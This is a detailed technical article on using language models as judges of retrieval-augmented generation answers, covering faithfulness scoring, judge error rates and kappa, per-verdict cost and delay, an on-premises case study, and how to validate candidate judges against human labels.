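# Language models as judges of retrieval-augmented answers: cost, delay, bias and sycophancy

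## What a judge does with a retrieval-augmented answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers questions using text it is given. A retriever first searches a document collection for relevant passages. The model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer, often with citations. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they combined the knowledge a model picks up in training with an external store it can search. The method makes up for two weaknesses that Es, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ragas*: a model has no information about events after its training, and it is poor at recalling facts that rarely appeared in its training text.

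Retrieval-augmented answers can still be wrong, so the people who run the system have to recheck them after every change of retriever, prompt or model. To do this at scale, they usually give a second language model, called the judge, the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and a rubric, which contains written criteria and a set of verdict categories. The judge then returns a verdict. A frontier judge is one of the strongest general models of its time, prompted to judge answers but not further trained to do so.

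### What there is to grade

Grading can start with the retrieved passages, since bad passages are unlikely to lead to a good answer. Es and colleagues measure the passages' relevance as the share of their sentences needed to answer the question, so irrelevant sentences lower the score. TREC, a long-running evaluation conference that the US standards institute NIST supports, scores passages by how much of the question they cover. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the organisers break each long question into sub-questions and assessors mark each passage from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the passage covers one sub-question, and a 4 means that it covers four or more.

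Faithfulness is the degree to which the passages support the claims in an answer, whether or not those claims are true. A faithful answer can therefore be false. In one test item from *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), somebody asks who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the passages describe the 2015 draft, when Minnesota had it. The answer "Minnesota" is faithful to those passages, but it is false for somebody asking in 2018, when Phoenix picked first. A true claim can also be unfaithful. If the answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers picked second in 2015, the addition is true, but it is unfaithful if the passages cover only Minnesota's pick.

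A judge of faithfulness has to set aside what it knows, which people find hard too. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found that human assessors occasionally recorded full support for a sentence, including one about Taylor Swift and Harry Styles, when the cited passage gave none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessors were relying on memory.

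Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the model drew on the document it cites rather than answering from memory and attaching a citation afterwards. By their measure, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A judge that sees only the finished text cannot check this, because it depends on how the model produced the answer.

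A faithful answer may also fail to address the question. Es and colleagues estimate an answer's relevance by having a model write questions that the answer would fit, then measuring how similar they are in meaning to the real question. This measure is not meant to check correctness, so a wrong answer on the right topic can score well. Checking correctness requires an outside standard, usually a reference answer that a person has written or checked. For long answers, the TREC organisers use a list of "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain, and count how many of the vital ones appear in full.

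When an answer has citations, a judge can grade each sentence against the passage it cites. TREC gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The total credit is 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. Needless citations lower precision, and missing citations lower recall. A sentence that cites the wrong passage can fail this test even if another retrieved passage supports it, so an answer's citation score can be lower than its faithfulness score.

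When the passages do not contain the answer, the system should refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues have the judge first decide whether a refusal is right, and only then compare answers on faithfulness, then completeness, and finally conciseness. A refusal is an error when the passages are sufficient. Under the rubric in *RAG-TESTER* (2026), an automated test system, an answer that admits to insufficient information passes if the question is labelled unanswerable. A test set can include such labels, but questions from real users do not have them. Without an explicit rule for refusals, the result depends on the scoring formula. The faithfulness score that Es and colleagues propose is the share of an answer's claims that the passages support, which is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a refusal that makes no claims.

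### Four ways to ask for a verdict

The cheapest format is one score for the whole answer, either on a scale such as 0 to 10 or as a pass or fail. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which did much to establish the use of language models as judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

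In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits testing a new version of a system against the old one. Comparing many systems becomes expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They propose judging every pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of calls. Because the verdict is relative, an answer can also win despite being unfaithful if the other is worse.

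A reference answer narrows the judge's task. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) has GPT-4.1 return 1 if an answer is consistent with the reference and 0 if it is not, on the grounds that a closed comparison is easier to automate. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) let the judge choose between "correct", "incorrect", "not attempted" and "unknown". The judge chooses "unknown" when it cannot tell whether the answer agrees with the reference.

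A reference can help a judge reject wrong answers. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the drop is large. Since GPT-4 had produced the reference unaided, the wrong answer in the prompt had been misleading it. However, somebody has to prepare the references, and they establish only correctness. An answer can match the reference without any help from the passages.

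In the remaining format, claim-by-claim checking, the judge divides the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, and compares each one with the passages. This method needs no reference answer, so it also works on live traffic. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) combines formats, checking claims to measure faithfulness and separately running a pairwise comparison in which the judge also sees the reference answer.

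### The RAGAS procedure on a four-claim answer

The best-known version of claim checking is the faithfulness score in RAGAS, the open-source toolkit that Es and colleagues released. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's help system: "My kettle has stopped working. Can I return it?" The retriever finds two passages in the shop's policy:

- "Customers may return faulty appliances within 30 days of purchase if they have the receipt."
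- "The shop pays the postage on faulty goods."

The system answers: "Yes, you can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase. You need the receipt, the shop pays the postage, and your refund will arrive within five working days."

The first prompt contains the question and the answer, without the passages, and instructs the judge to turn each sentence into one or more statements. The second prompt contains the passages and the list of statements. For every statement the judge writes a brief rationale (its own reasoning in support of the verdict) and then a Yes or a No:

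| Claim | Rationale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase. | A broken kettle is a faulty appliance, and the first passage gives 30 days. | Yes |
| The customer needs the receipt. | The first passage makes this a condition. | Yes |
| The shop pays the postage. | The second passage states it. | Yes |
| The refund will arrive within five working days. | Neither passage mentions when refunds arrive. | No |

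The last step is to compute faithfulness, F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge found supported. Here, F = 3/4 = 0.75.

The same answer can get a different score depending on how the judge divides it into claims. If the judge had split the first sentence into two claims (the kettle can be returned; the limit is 30 days), the score would be 4/5, or 0.80. If it had merged the claims about the receipt and the postage, the score would be 2/3, or 0.67. If the first step leaves out the refund claim, the score is 1.0, and no later step can correct it. This is one reason *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, which runs a current version of RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge, keeps answers to a single sentence.

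The formula also gives every claim equal weight. The invented refund date lowers the score by a quarter, just as a mistake about postage would, even though the date may be the only thing the customer acts on. Anyone who needs a pass or fail result has to add a threshold. The strictest threshold fails any answer with an unsupported claim, including this one.

Es and colleagues tested the procedure on questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page's introduction and another without any text, and two annotators decided which was more faithful. Claim checking picked the same answer as the annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% for a single score from 0 to 10 and 54% for asking the model which answer was better, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

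The gap is wide, but the test was easy, because an answer written without any source is much easier to catch than one that follows its source and then adds a detail, like the refund date. The 0-to-10 score also suffered from ties, which the experimenters broke at random. The judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a weak model by present standards. These figures are good evidence that splitting an answer helped a weak judge, but they don't show whether a frontier judge would gain as much.

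### Why strong general models became the usual judges

Human grading is the obvious standard, but it is slow. Even with NIST's assessors, the TREC 2024 organisers could check only the first citation of each sentence, on 36 topics. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference, which is unreliable when a good answer can take many forms.

Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, comparing pairs of chatbot answers, agreed with human experts in 85% of cases when ties were excluded, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. A prompted model could also start on a new task the same day and give reasons for its verdicts. The result did much to encourage the use of models as judges, though it concerned which chatbot reply people prefer, with no passages to check. Judging against passages is harder. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models that Xu and colleagues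 tested, barely reached 55% accuracy on their pairs when its verdict had to stay the same after the two answers were swapped.

Cheaper tools exist for checking support, including small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, but their accuracy carries over poorly from one kind of text to another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured how well eight automatic scorers separate supported from unsupported sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of these small models was the best of the eight on a set of short claims, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on a set of long answers. A prompted general model had no such drop, but it was not the best on every set, it cost about 100 times as much, and its verdicts could vary from run to run.

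One can also train a small judge for a single document collection, as Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) do in *ARES*. Their system generates training data from the collection, but it also needs about 150 or more human-labelled examples. Most people setting up a judge would rather write a prompt, in which case it makes sense to use a strong model. Cheng and colleagues observed that a more powerful grader was more accurate, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for one of their tests.

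### Counting a judge's mistakes

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels on the same answers shows how good the judge is. Suppose people grade 100 answers and pass 80. The judge passes 78 of those 80, and also 12 of the 20 that people failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Humans fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and people agree on 78 + 8 = 86 of the 100 answers. The false rejection rate, the share of good answers that the judge fails, is 2/80, or 2.5%. The false acceptance rate, the share of bad answers that it passes, is 12/20, or 60%. If the judge is there to stop bad answers, it misses more than half of them. Agreement is high despite this because most of the answers were good, and a judge that passed every answer would still agree with people 80% of the time.

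Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. People pass 80% of the answers and the judge passes 90%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, which makes 74% in all. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

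κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a set in which half the answers are bad, agreement drops from 86% to about 69% and kappa from 0.46 to about 0.38. Kappas from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for ranking judges, and the two error rates are more useful for deciding what to do with a verdict.

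The error rates can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. The judge here passes 90% of answers, but only 80% are good. Subtracting the false acceptance rate from the overall pass rate, then dividing by the difference between the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers, gives the true figure: (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.975 − 0.60) = 0.80. ARES makes a similar correction with more careful statistics and adds a confidence interval. The correction holds only while new answers resemble the labelled ones, and it cannot identify the 12 bad answers that the judge passed.

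Twenty bad answers are too few for a good estimate of a judge's false acceptance rate. If the judge accepts 12 of them, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 78%. A random sample from a system that mostly works will contain few bad answers, so whoever builds the test set usually has to search for them.

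## Working out what a verdict costs and how long it takes

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Tokens that the customer sends (input) are cheaper than tokens that the model writes (output), usually by a factor of five. Grading one answer therefore costs

calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

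or, when the calls differ, the sum of these amounts over all of them. Most of what a RAG judge reads is passages, so the bill depends heavily on how many times it has to read them.

### One answer graded three ways

Suppose the retriever supplies 4,000 tokens of passages and the system writes a 300-token answer containing ten claims. Suppose also that the rubric and question together take 500 tokens, each claim takes 25, and a rationale and verdict together take 150 for a whole answer or 50 for a single claim. Anyone repeating the calculation should replace these assumed figures with counts from their own logs.

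The simplest design puts everything into one call. The second follows the RAGAS procedure. One call, which does not include the passages, extracts the claims (800 tokens in, 250 out), and another checks all ten claims together (4,750 in, 500 out). The third extracts the claims in the same way but checks each in a separate call, which means sending the passages ten times.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
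|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole answer | 1 | 4,800 | 150 |
| Claim extraction, then one joint check | 2 | 5,550 | 750 |
| Claim extraction, then one call per claim | 11 | 46,050 | 750 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, both from November 2026, give the same price for the two companies' flagships: $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price the joint check costs 5,550 × $8/1,000,000 + 750 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.0444 + $0.0300, or about 7.4 cents an answer. Google Cloud charges half as much for Gemini 4 Argon, though until a promotion ended on 30 November it charged a quarter. Among cheap models, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 in September. For a service that grades 100,000 answers a day, the daily bills are:

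| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call | Joint check | One call per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4,440 | $7,440 | $39,840 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $2,220 | $3,720 | $19,920 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $555 | $930 | $4,980 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $143 | $251 | $1,264 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $56 | $93 | $498 |

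The choice of model changes the bill by a factor of up to 80, and the choice of design by about nine. A saving on one can be lost on the other. For example, Haiku with one call per claim costs more than Fable with one call per answer. At flagship prices, even the joint check costs about $2.7 million a year, so few teams will want to run it on every answer at the full rate.

### Caching, batches and samples

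Prompt caching removes most of the waste in the third design. The provider stores the opening part of a prompt after processing it, and charges much less when a later call begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. If the rubric, question and passages come first in the prompt and the claim comes last, the first of the ten checks stores 4,500 tokens and the other nine read them back. The cost per answer drops from 39.8 cents to 10.0:

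| Part of the bill | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claim extraction (800 tokens in, 250 out) | $0.0164 |
| Storing 4,500 tokens once | $0.0450 |
| Reading them back nine times | $0.0162 |
| Ten claims, sent at the ordinary price | $0.0020 |
| Ten rationales and verdicts | $0.0200 |
| Total | $0.0996 |

That is still a third more than the joint check, but a modest gain in accuracy could now justify the difference. The first call has to store the text before the others can reuse it, so ten calls sent at the same instant may each cost full price.

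Caching saves much less in the one-call design, because each answer comes with different passages and only the rubric repeats. Caching all 500 tokens of instructions would save less than half a cent per answer. Some rubrics are also too short to cache. The minimum for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is 512 tokens, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Google adds a storage fee, which for Flash-Lite is $1 per million tokens per hour, four times the price of sending the text once, so it makes sense to delete a cached prompt as soon as the last claim is done.

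Anthropic and Google charge half price for everything processed in a batch, where the customer submits a large set of requests and accepts that the results will come later. For work that can wait a few hours but not overnight, OpenAI takes 30% off if it has two hours to finish and 40% off if it has eight. Anthropic lets customers combine the batch and caching discounts, but they can't control when each request in a batch runs, so some may miss the cache.

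For measuring quality, judging a random sample of answers saves far more than either discount. A pass rate estimated from 2,000 randomly chosen answers has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if the true rate is 90%, whether the service handles 100,000 answers a day or ten million. With the joint check at the full flagship price, those 2,000 verdicts cost $149. The margin covers only random variation in which answers are sampled, and a larger sample doesn't correct the judge's errors.

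Catching bad answers before users read them requires grading every answer, not just a sample. A common way to afford this is to have a cheap judge grade everything and pass doubtful cases to a stronger one. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a small judge of this kind for answers about company accounts. If the probabilities of its two most likely verdicts are less than 0.15 apart, the case goes to a human or a larger model. If GPT-6 Luna graded all 100,000 answers in one call each and sent 5% of them to a flagship for a joint check, the day would cost about $56 + $372 = $428. However, a cheap judge can give a wrong verdict a high probability, and those mistakes never reach the stronger judge. Agand warns that a model can give its first choice a probability of 0.99 despite "high internal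 confusion".

### Paying for reasoning nobody reads

The calculations so far assume that the judge writes only a short rationale and a verdict. Most flagship models now also write reasoning before their visible reply, and the customer pays for it even if it stays hidden. Google Cloud's output price covers "response and reasoning". The customer may not be able to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort settings for that model from "low" to "max", with no setting for none. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels and uses "high" by default.

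Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so in the one-call design 960 output tokens cost as much as the whole 4,800-token prompt. At flagship prices, a judge that reasons for 1,000 tokens before its verdict costs 8.4 cents per answer, up from 4.4. With one call per claim, reasoning at that length before each verdict adds 11,000 tokens and 44 cents, more than four times the cached bill of 10 cents. Caching the prompt but leaving the reasoning level at its default may therefore reduce only the smaller part of the bill.

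The amount a judge writes before its verdict varies with the model and the task. In Agand's tests of frontier models, the median was 278.5 tokens without a length cap, which would add about a cent to the cost of a verdict from a flagship model. A cap limits this cost but can cut off the reply before the verdict. When Agand capped Gemini-3-Flash-Preview at 100 tokens, 37% of its replies contained no readable verdict. If the customer pays for those replies too, each usable verdict costs about 1.6 times the nominal price.

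Reasoning may still be worth paying for. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small open models from the Qwen 3 family as judges with their reasoning mode on and off. The models had to pick the better of two replies in RewardBench, a collection of such pairs with known winners. The experimenters measured compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), averaged over the four categories of the test:

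| Setup | Accuracy | Compute relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reasoning | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Reference answer in the prompt | 85.3% | 1.42 |
| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 1.82 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points with less than twice the compute, while adding seven examples raised it by 4.5 points with eight times the compute. Nearly all of the gain from reasoning came from the two hardest categories. Reasoning added only one point on ordinary chat, and a rubric worked better than reasoning on safety questions. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on hard chat pairs and safety questions.

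Costs don't rise in proportion to compute, because providers charge five times as much for writing a token as for reading one, though both take roughly the same arithmetic. If the plain judge writes little besides its verdict, then 1.82 times the compute means that the reasoning judge writes about 0.82 tokens for each token it reads, and its bill is about 1 + 0.82 × 5 = 5.1 times as high. The seven examples can be the same in every call, so they can be cached. At a twentieth of the input price, they would add only about 36% to the plain judge's bill. At commercial prices, adding examples would therefore probably be cheaper than reasoning, though reasoning would still be more accurate.

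RewardBench also has no passages to check. In a RAG prompt, each solved example would need its own passages, and seven examples at the sizes used above would come to about 30,000 tokens. Reading those tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra's cache would still cost only 1.2 cents per verdict, compared with 4 cents for 1,000 tokens of reasoning. These experiments don't show whether reasoning gains ten points, or any, on questions of faithfulness.

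### Where the time goes

The delay before a verdict has three main parts. The judge has to read the prompt, which is fast because it can process many tokens in parallel. It then has to write its output one token at a time, which is slow. And if one call needs the result of another, the second has to wait. Added to each round of calls is some time on the network and in the provider's queue:

delay = sum over rounds of (network and queue + time to read the prompt + output tokens / writing speed)

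Calls that run side by side count as one round, which lasts as long as the slowest of them. This makes delay behave differently from cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a writing speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from earlier in 2026. At that speed, the three designs would spend the following time on writing alone:

| Design | Rounds | Writing time | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
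|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole answer | 1 | 2.8 s | 21.8 s |
| Claim extraction, then one joint check | 2 | 14.2 s | 52.1 s |
| Claim extraction, then ten calls side by side | 2 | 5.7 s | 43.6 s |

The design with one call per claim costs the most but finishes well before the joint check, because ten short rationales written in parallel take no longer than one. Filling the cache first adds a round of calls and brings the total time to 6.6 seconds. Real delays will be longer than these figures, which leave out the time spent reading the prompt, crossing the network and waiting in the queue. Those times vary with the load on the provider, so a team should measure delays on its own prompts and look at the slowest 5% of calls as well as the median.

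None of this matters much for overnight evaluation. A team comparing two versions of its retriever only needs the whole job to finish by morning, so it can use batch pricing, a reasoning model and as many rounds as it likes within that time.

If a check has to finish before the user sees the answer, judging adds to the time they have already waited for retrieval and writing. Such a check can't use batch processing, and speed may cost extra. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, which would bring the one-call design to $8,880 a day, compared with $2,220 for the same verdicts in an overnight batch. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard rate, and will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027. Since writing takes most of the judge's time, the obvious remedy is to have it write less, down to a verdict of one token.

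### Agand's test of a one-token verdict

Agand's judge goes to that extreme. It is trained to give the verdict before the rationale ("label-first"), so generation can stop after the first token. If the verdict is negative, the judge can continue and write the explanation. It has 3 billion parameters and is based on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct.

To measure how much time is saved by skipping the reasoning, Agand timed 100 prompts, half short and half long, on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). One condition stopped after a one-token verdict, while in the other a model reasoned for up to 150 tokens before giving its verdict.

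| Condition | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | 142.6 ms | 217.8 ms |
| Up to 150 tokens of reasoning | 4,092.5 ms | 4,178.6 ms |

The ratio of the medians is 28.7. Agand does not name the model in the slow condition, but it was probably the untrained version of the same 3-billion-parameter model, which appears elsewhere in the paper with a limit of 150 reasoning tokens. The timings are consistent with this. In the slow condition, the model wrote about 149 more tokens and took 3,950 ms longer, or 26.5 ms per token. At that rate, about 116 ms of the fast condition's time is left for reading the prompt.

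If so, the whole gain comes from writing fewer tokens. Any model of that size that stopped after one token would be equally fast, including the untrained one, so training affects the quality of the verdict rather than its speed. The test also doesn't compare the small judge's speed with a frontier judge's. Agand says frontier judges take 2 to 4 seconds but doesn't report timing one. At 52.8 tokens per second, a judge could write roughly 100 to 200 tokens in that time, so the figure is plausible for a judge that writes a short rationale but much too low for one that reasons at length.

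Agand's larger claim, a speedup of more than 53 times, is an extrapolation. Agand takes the median of 278.5 tokens from the tests of frontier models and assumes those tokens would be generated at the speed of the A40 run. In the introduction, Agand also promises audits in under 50 ms, but the judge's measured median is nearly three times that. By the estimate above, reading the prompt alone takes longer than 50 ms, so shortening the output further could not have met the target on this hardware.

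143 ms is still a good result for a check before display, since few people would notice it after waiting for an answer. The check also runs on a GPU the team runs itself, so there is no provider's queue or per-token charge, but the team pays for the GPU even when it is idle.

### When the text cannot leave the building

Some organisations cannot send their documents to a provider at any price. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a RAG assistant that helps technicians with support tickets at the Romanian agency that finances rural investments. The tickets contain personal data, and the agency could not use a cloud judge because its rules forbid sending any of the text to an outside service.

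Mușetoiu wanted the judgment of a very large model, and ran GLM-5.2 on the office machine that also served the assistant. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the machine's 64 GB of memory. But it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's parts. The machine kept the shared core in memory and fetched the other parts from disk as needed.

The judge worked, but very slowly. It took about 73 seconds to read a 708-token prompt and then wrote 0.2 to 0.3 tokens per second, so one verdict took 10 to 13 minutes. Writing took nine-tenths of that time and must have produced 100 to 200 tokens. The full run produced 151 verdicts in 23.2 hours over a weekend. At that pace, 100,000 answers would take about 21 months. A cloud judge at flagship prices could have graded all 151 for about $2, so the reason for accepting the delay was privacy rather than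 money.

When verdicts are this slow, mistakes in the setup waste a lot of time. Early on, the judge spread its reply over many lines and reached its token limit before finishing, and the retry wasted half an hour. Mușetoiu changed the format to a single line with the scores first and the free text last, so that a truncated reply would still contain the verdict. All 151 verdicts in the final run were readable. Putting the scores first would also protect the verdicts of a cloud judge with a tight token limit, provided the limit leaves room for any hidden reasoning.

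The rubric caused more trouble. The judge compared the assistant's answer with the way a technician had resolved the ticket. The agency lets the assistant propose fixes but not make changes, and the first rubric treated an answer as faulty if it only suggested a correction that the technician had carried out. The judge therefore reported a hallucination rate of 60%, and nearly all of these reports were false alarms. Mușetoiu discovered this by reading 20 of the verdicts, and restarted the run with a new rubric. The new one removed the false alarms but erred slightly the other way. Most answers now received the middle grade for agreement, and a field meant to flag gaps in the document collection was "true" every time, which made it useless.

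Mușetoiu then checked the first 21 verdicts under the corrected rubric by hand and found about 76% of them sound. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 55% and 89%. In one of the errors, the judge had failed an answer under both rubrics even though it matched the technician's resolution almost word for word. The audit eventually covered 45 of the 151 verdicts, mostly from the top and bottom of the scale, where the judge was least reliable. Human review overturned at least three of the five verdicts of outright disagreement. Verdicts in the middle of the scale were more reliable.

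The averages still helped the team decide where to look first. The agency's main portal had a mean grade of 3.0 out of 5, while most other applications averaged between 4.3 and 4.6. Mușetoiu followed up the judge's comments about missing database scripts and found that the system had been splitting tickets, often separating the script from the description of the problem. The fix was to give the assistant the whole ticket.

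On the 27 affected tickets in the sample, simple text matching showed that the share of key table and procedure names appearing in the assistant's answers rose from 46% to 83%. When the slow judge graded the same 27 answers again overnight, its scores showed no significant change, partly because they were already near the top of the scale. The judge's scores had pointed to the problem, but text matching, which costs almost nothing and runs in an instant, was the better measure of whether the repair had worked. Mușetoiu now uses the judge's averages to decide where to look and requires a person to confirm any single verdict before acting on it.

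## Comparing candidate judges with human labels

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it grades, so a team can't look them up as it can prices. The team has to label some of its own system's answers by hand, run each candidate judge on them and count the mistakes.

### Building the labelled set

The set should start with answers drawn at random from real use, since these have the mix of good and bad that the judge will have to grade. The team then has to add bad answers, since a random draw will contain few. If a judge accepts 20 out of 100 bad answers, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate runs from about 13% to 29%, which is narrow enough to rule out a very poor judge but too wide to choose between two decent ones.

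Changing one detail of a sound answer is a simple way to make a hard case. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 kinds of change, including a wrong date, a reversed cause and effect, and a specific truth restated as a general one. Someone has to check the altered answers, because a model told to insert one error may insert none or several. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of how well judges catch errors in the work of AI research agents, two annotators confirmed that each altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. The set also needs questions that the passages cannot answer, some paired with a proper refusal and some with an invented answer.

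The team should record which answers were drawn at random and use only those to estimate how often the system is right. Inserted errors show how well a judge catches errors of that kind, but not how common such errors are.

Two people then grade every answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence their grades. In the TREC 2024 organisers' comparison of human and model labels, Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o and human assessors gave the same support label, on a three-level scale, in 56% of cases when the assessors worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors started from GPT-4o's labels and corrected them. Seeing the labels may have helped some assessors avoid mistakes, but people also tend to leave a plausible label alone, so a judge tested against such labels will look better than it is.

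The same comparison shows the risk of relying on one person's labels. When an independent assessor relabelled disputed cases, the new labels agreed better with GPT-4o's than with the original assessor's. The team should therefore measure how well its two graders agree before they resolve their disagreements. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, and the team should fix it before using it to test a judge.

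It also makes sense to write the judge's prompt using one part of the human-labelled set and measure the judge's errors on the rest. Every candidate should grade the same answers, and the team should calculate the false acceptance rate, false rejection rate and kappa for each category, such as refusals, long answers and answers with one altered detail. To compare two judges, the team can count the answers on which only one of them was right. If judge A alone is right on 24 answers and judge B alone on 10, equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

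*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that research legal questions, compared three candidate judges with three attorneys. All six marked the same 341 rubric items, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions, and the attorneys' majority vote served as the reference. Individual attorneys matched the majority on 83.4% of items, for a kappa of 0.644. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.708 to 0.726, too close to decide between them. The paper selected GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were the most balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false fails.

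Balance mattered because an answer in that test passes only if every item passes. If a judge wrongly fails 7% of good items and its errors are independent, it will pass a flawless ten-item answer only 0.93¹⁰ = 48% of the time. The strictest threshold for claim checking, which fails any answer with an unsupported claim, has the same problem. A judge that looks accurate on individual claims can often be wrong about whole answers, so the team should measure the judge's errors on whichever of the two it will use the verdicts for.

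### Why a public ranking is a poor substitute

It would be much less work to pick the top judge from a published benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested how far such rankings carry over. They ran 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot replies with votes from human experts. JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains the pairs with known winners described earlier. These are some of their results:

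| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

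Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Some of the movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that a difference of less than 0.01 can change a judge's rank. But Llama's low rank on JudgeBench reflects a large gap in scores, with a kappa of 0.283 compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. JudgeBench tests whether judges can pick the correct answer rather than the one people prefer. Only Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

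On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about one in three because there are three possible verdicts (the first reply, the second or a tie). That rate can't explain the whole gap, because raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78, and the best judge got only 0.511.

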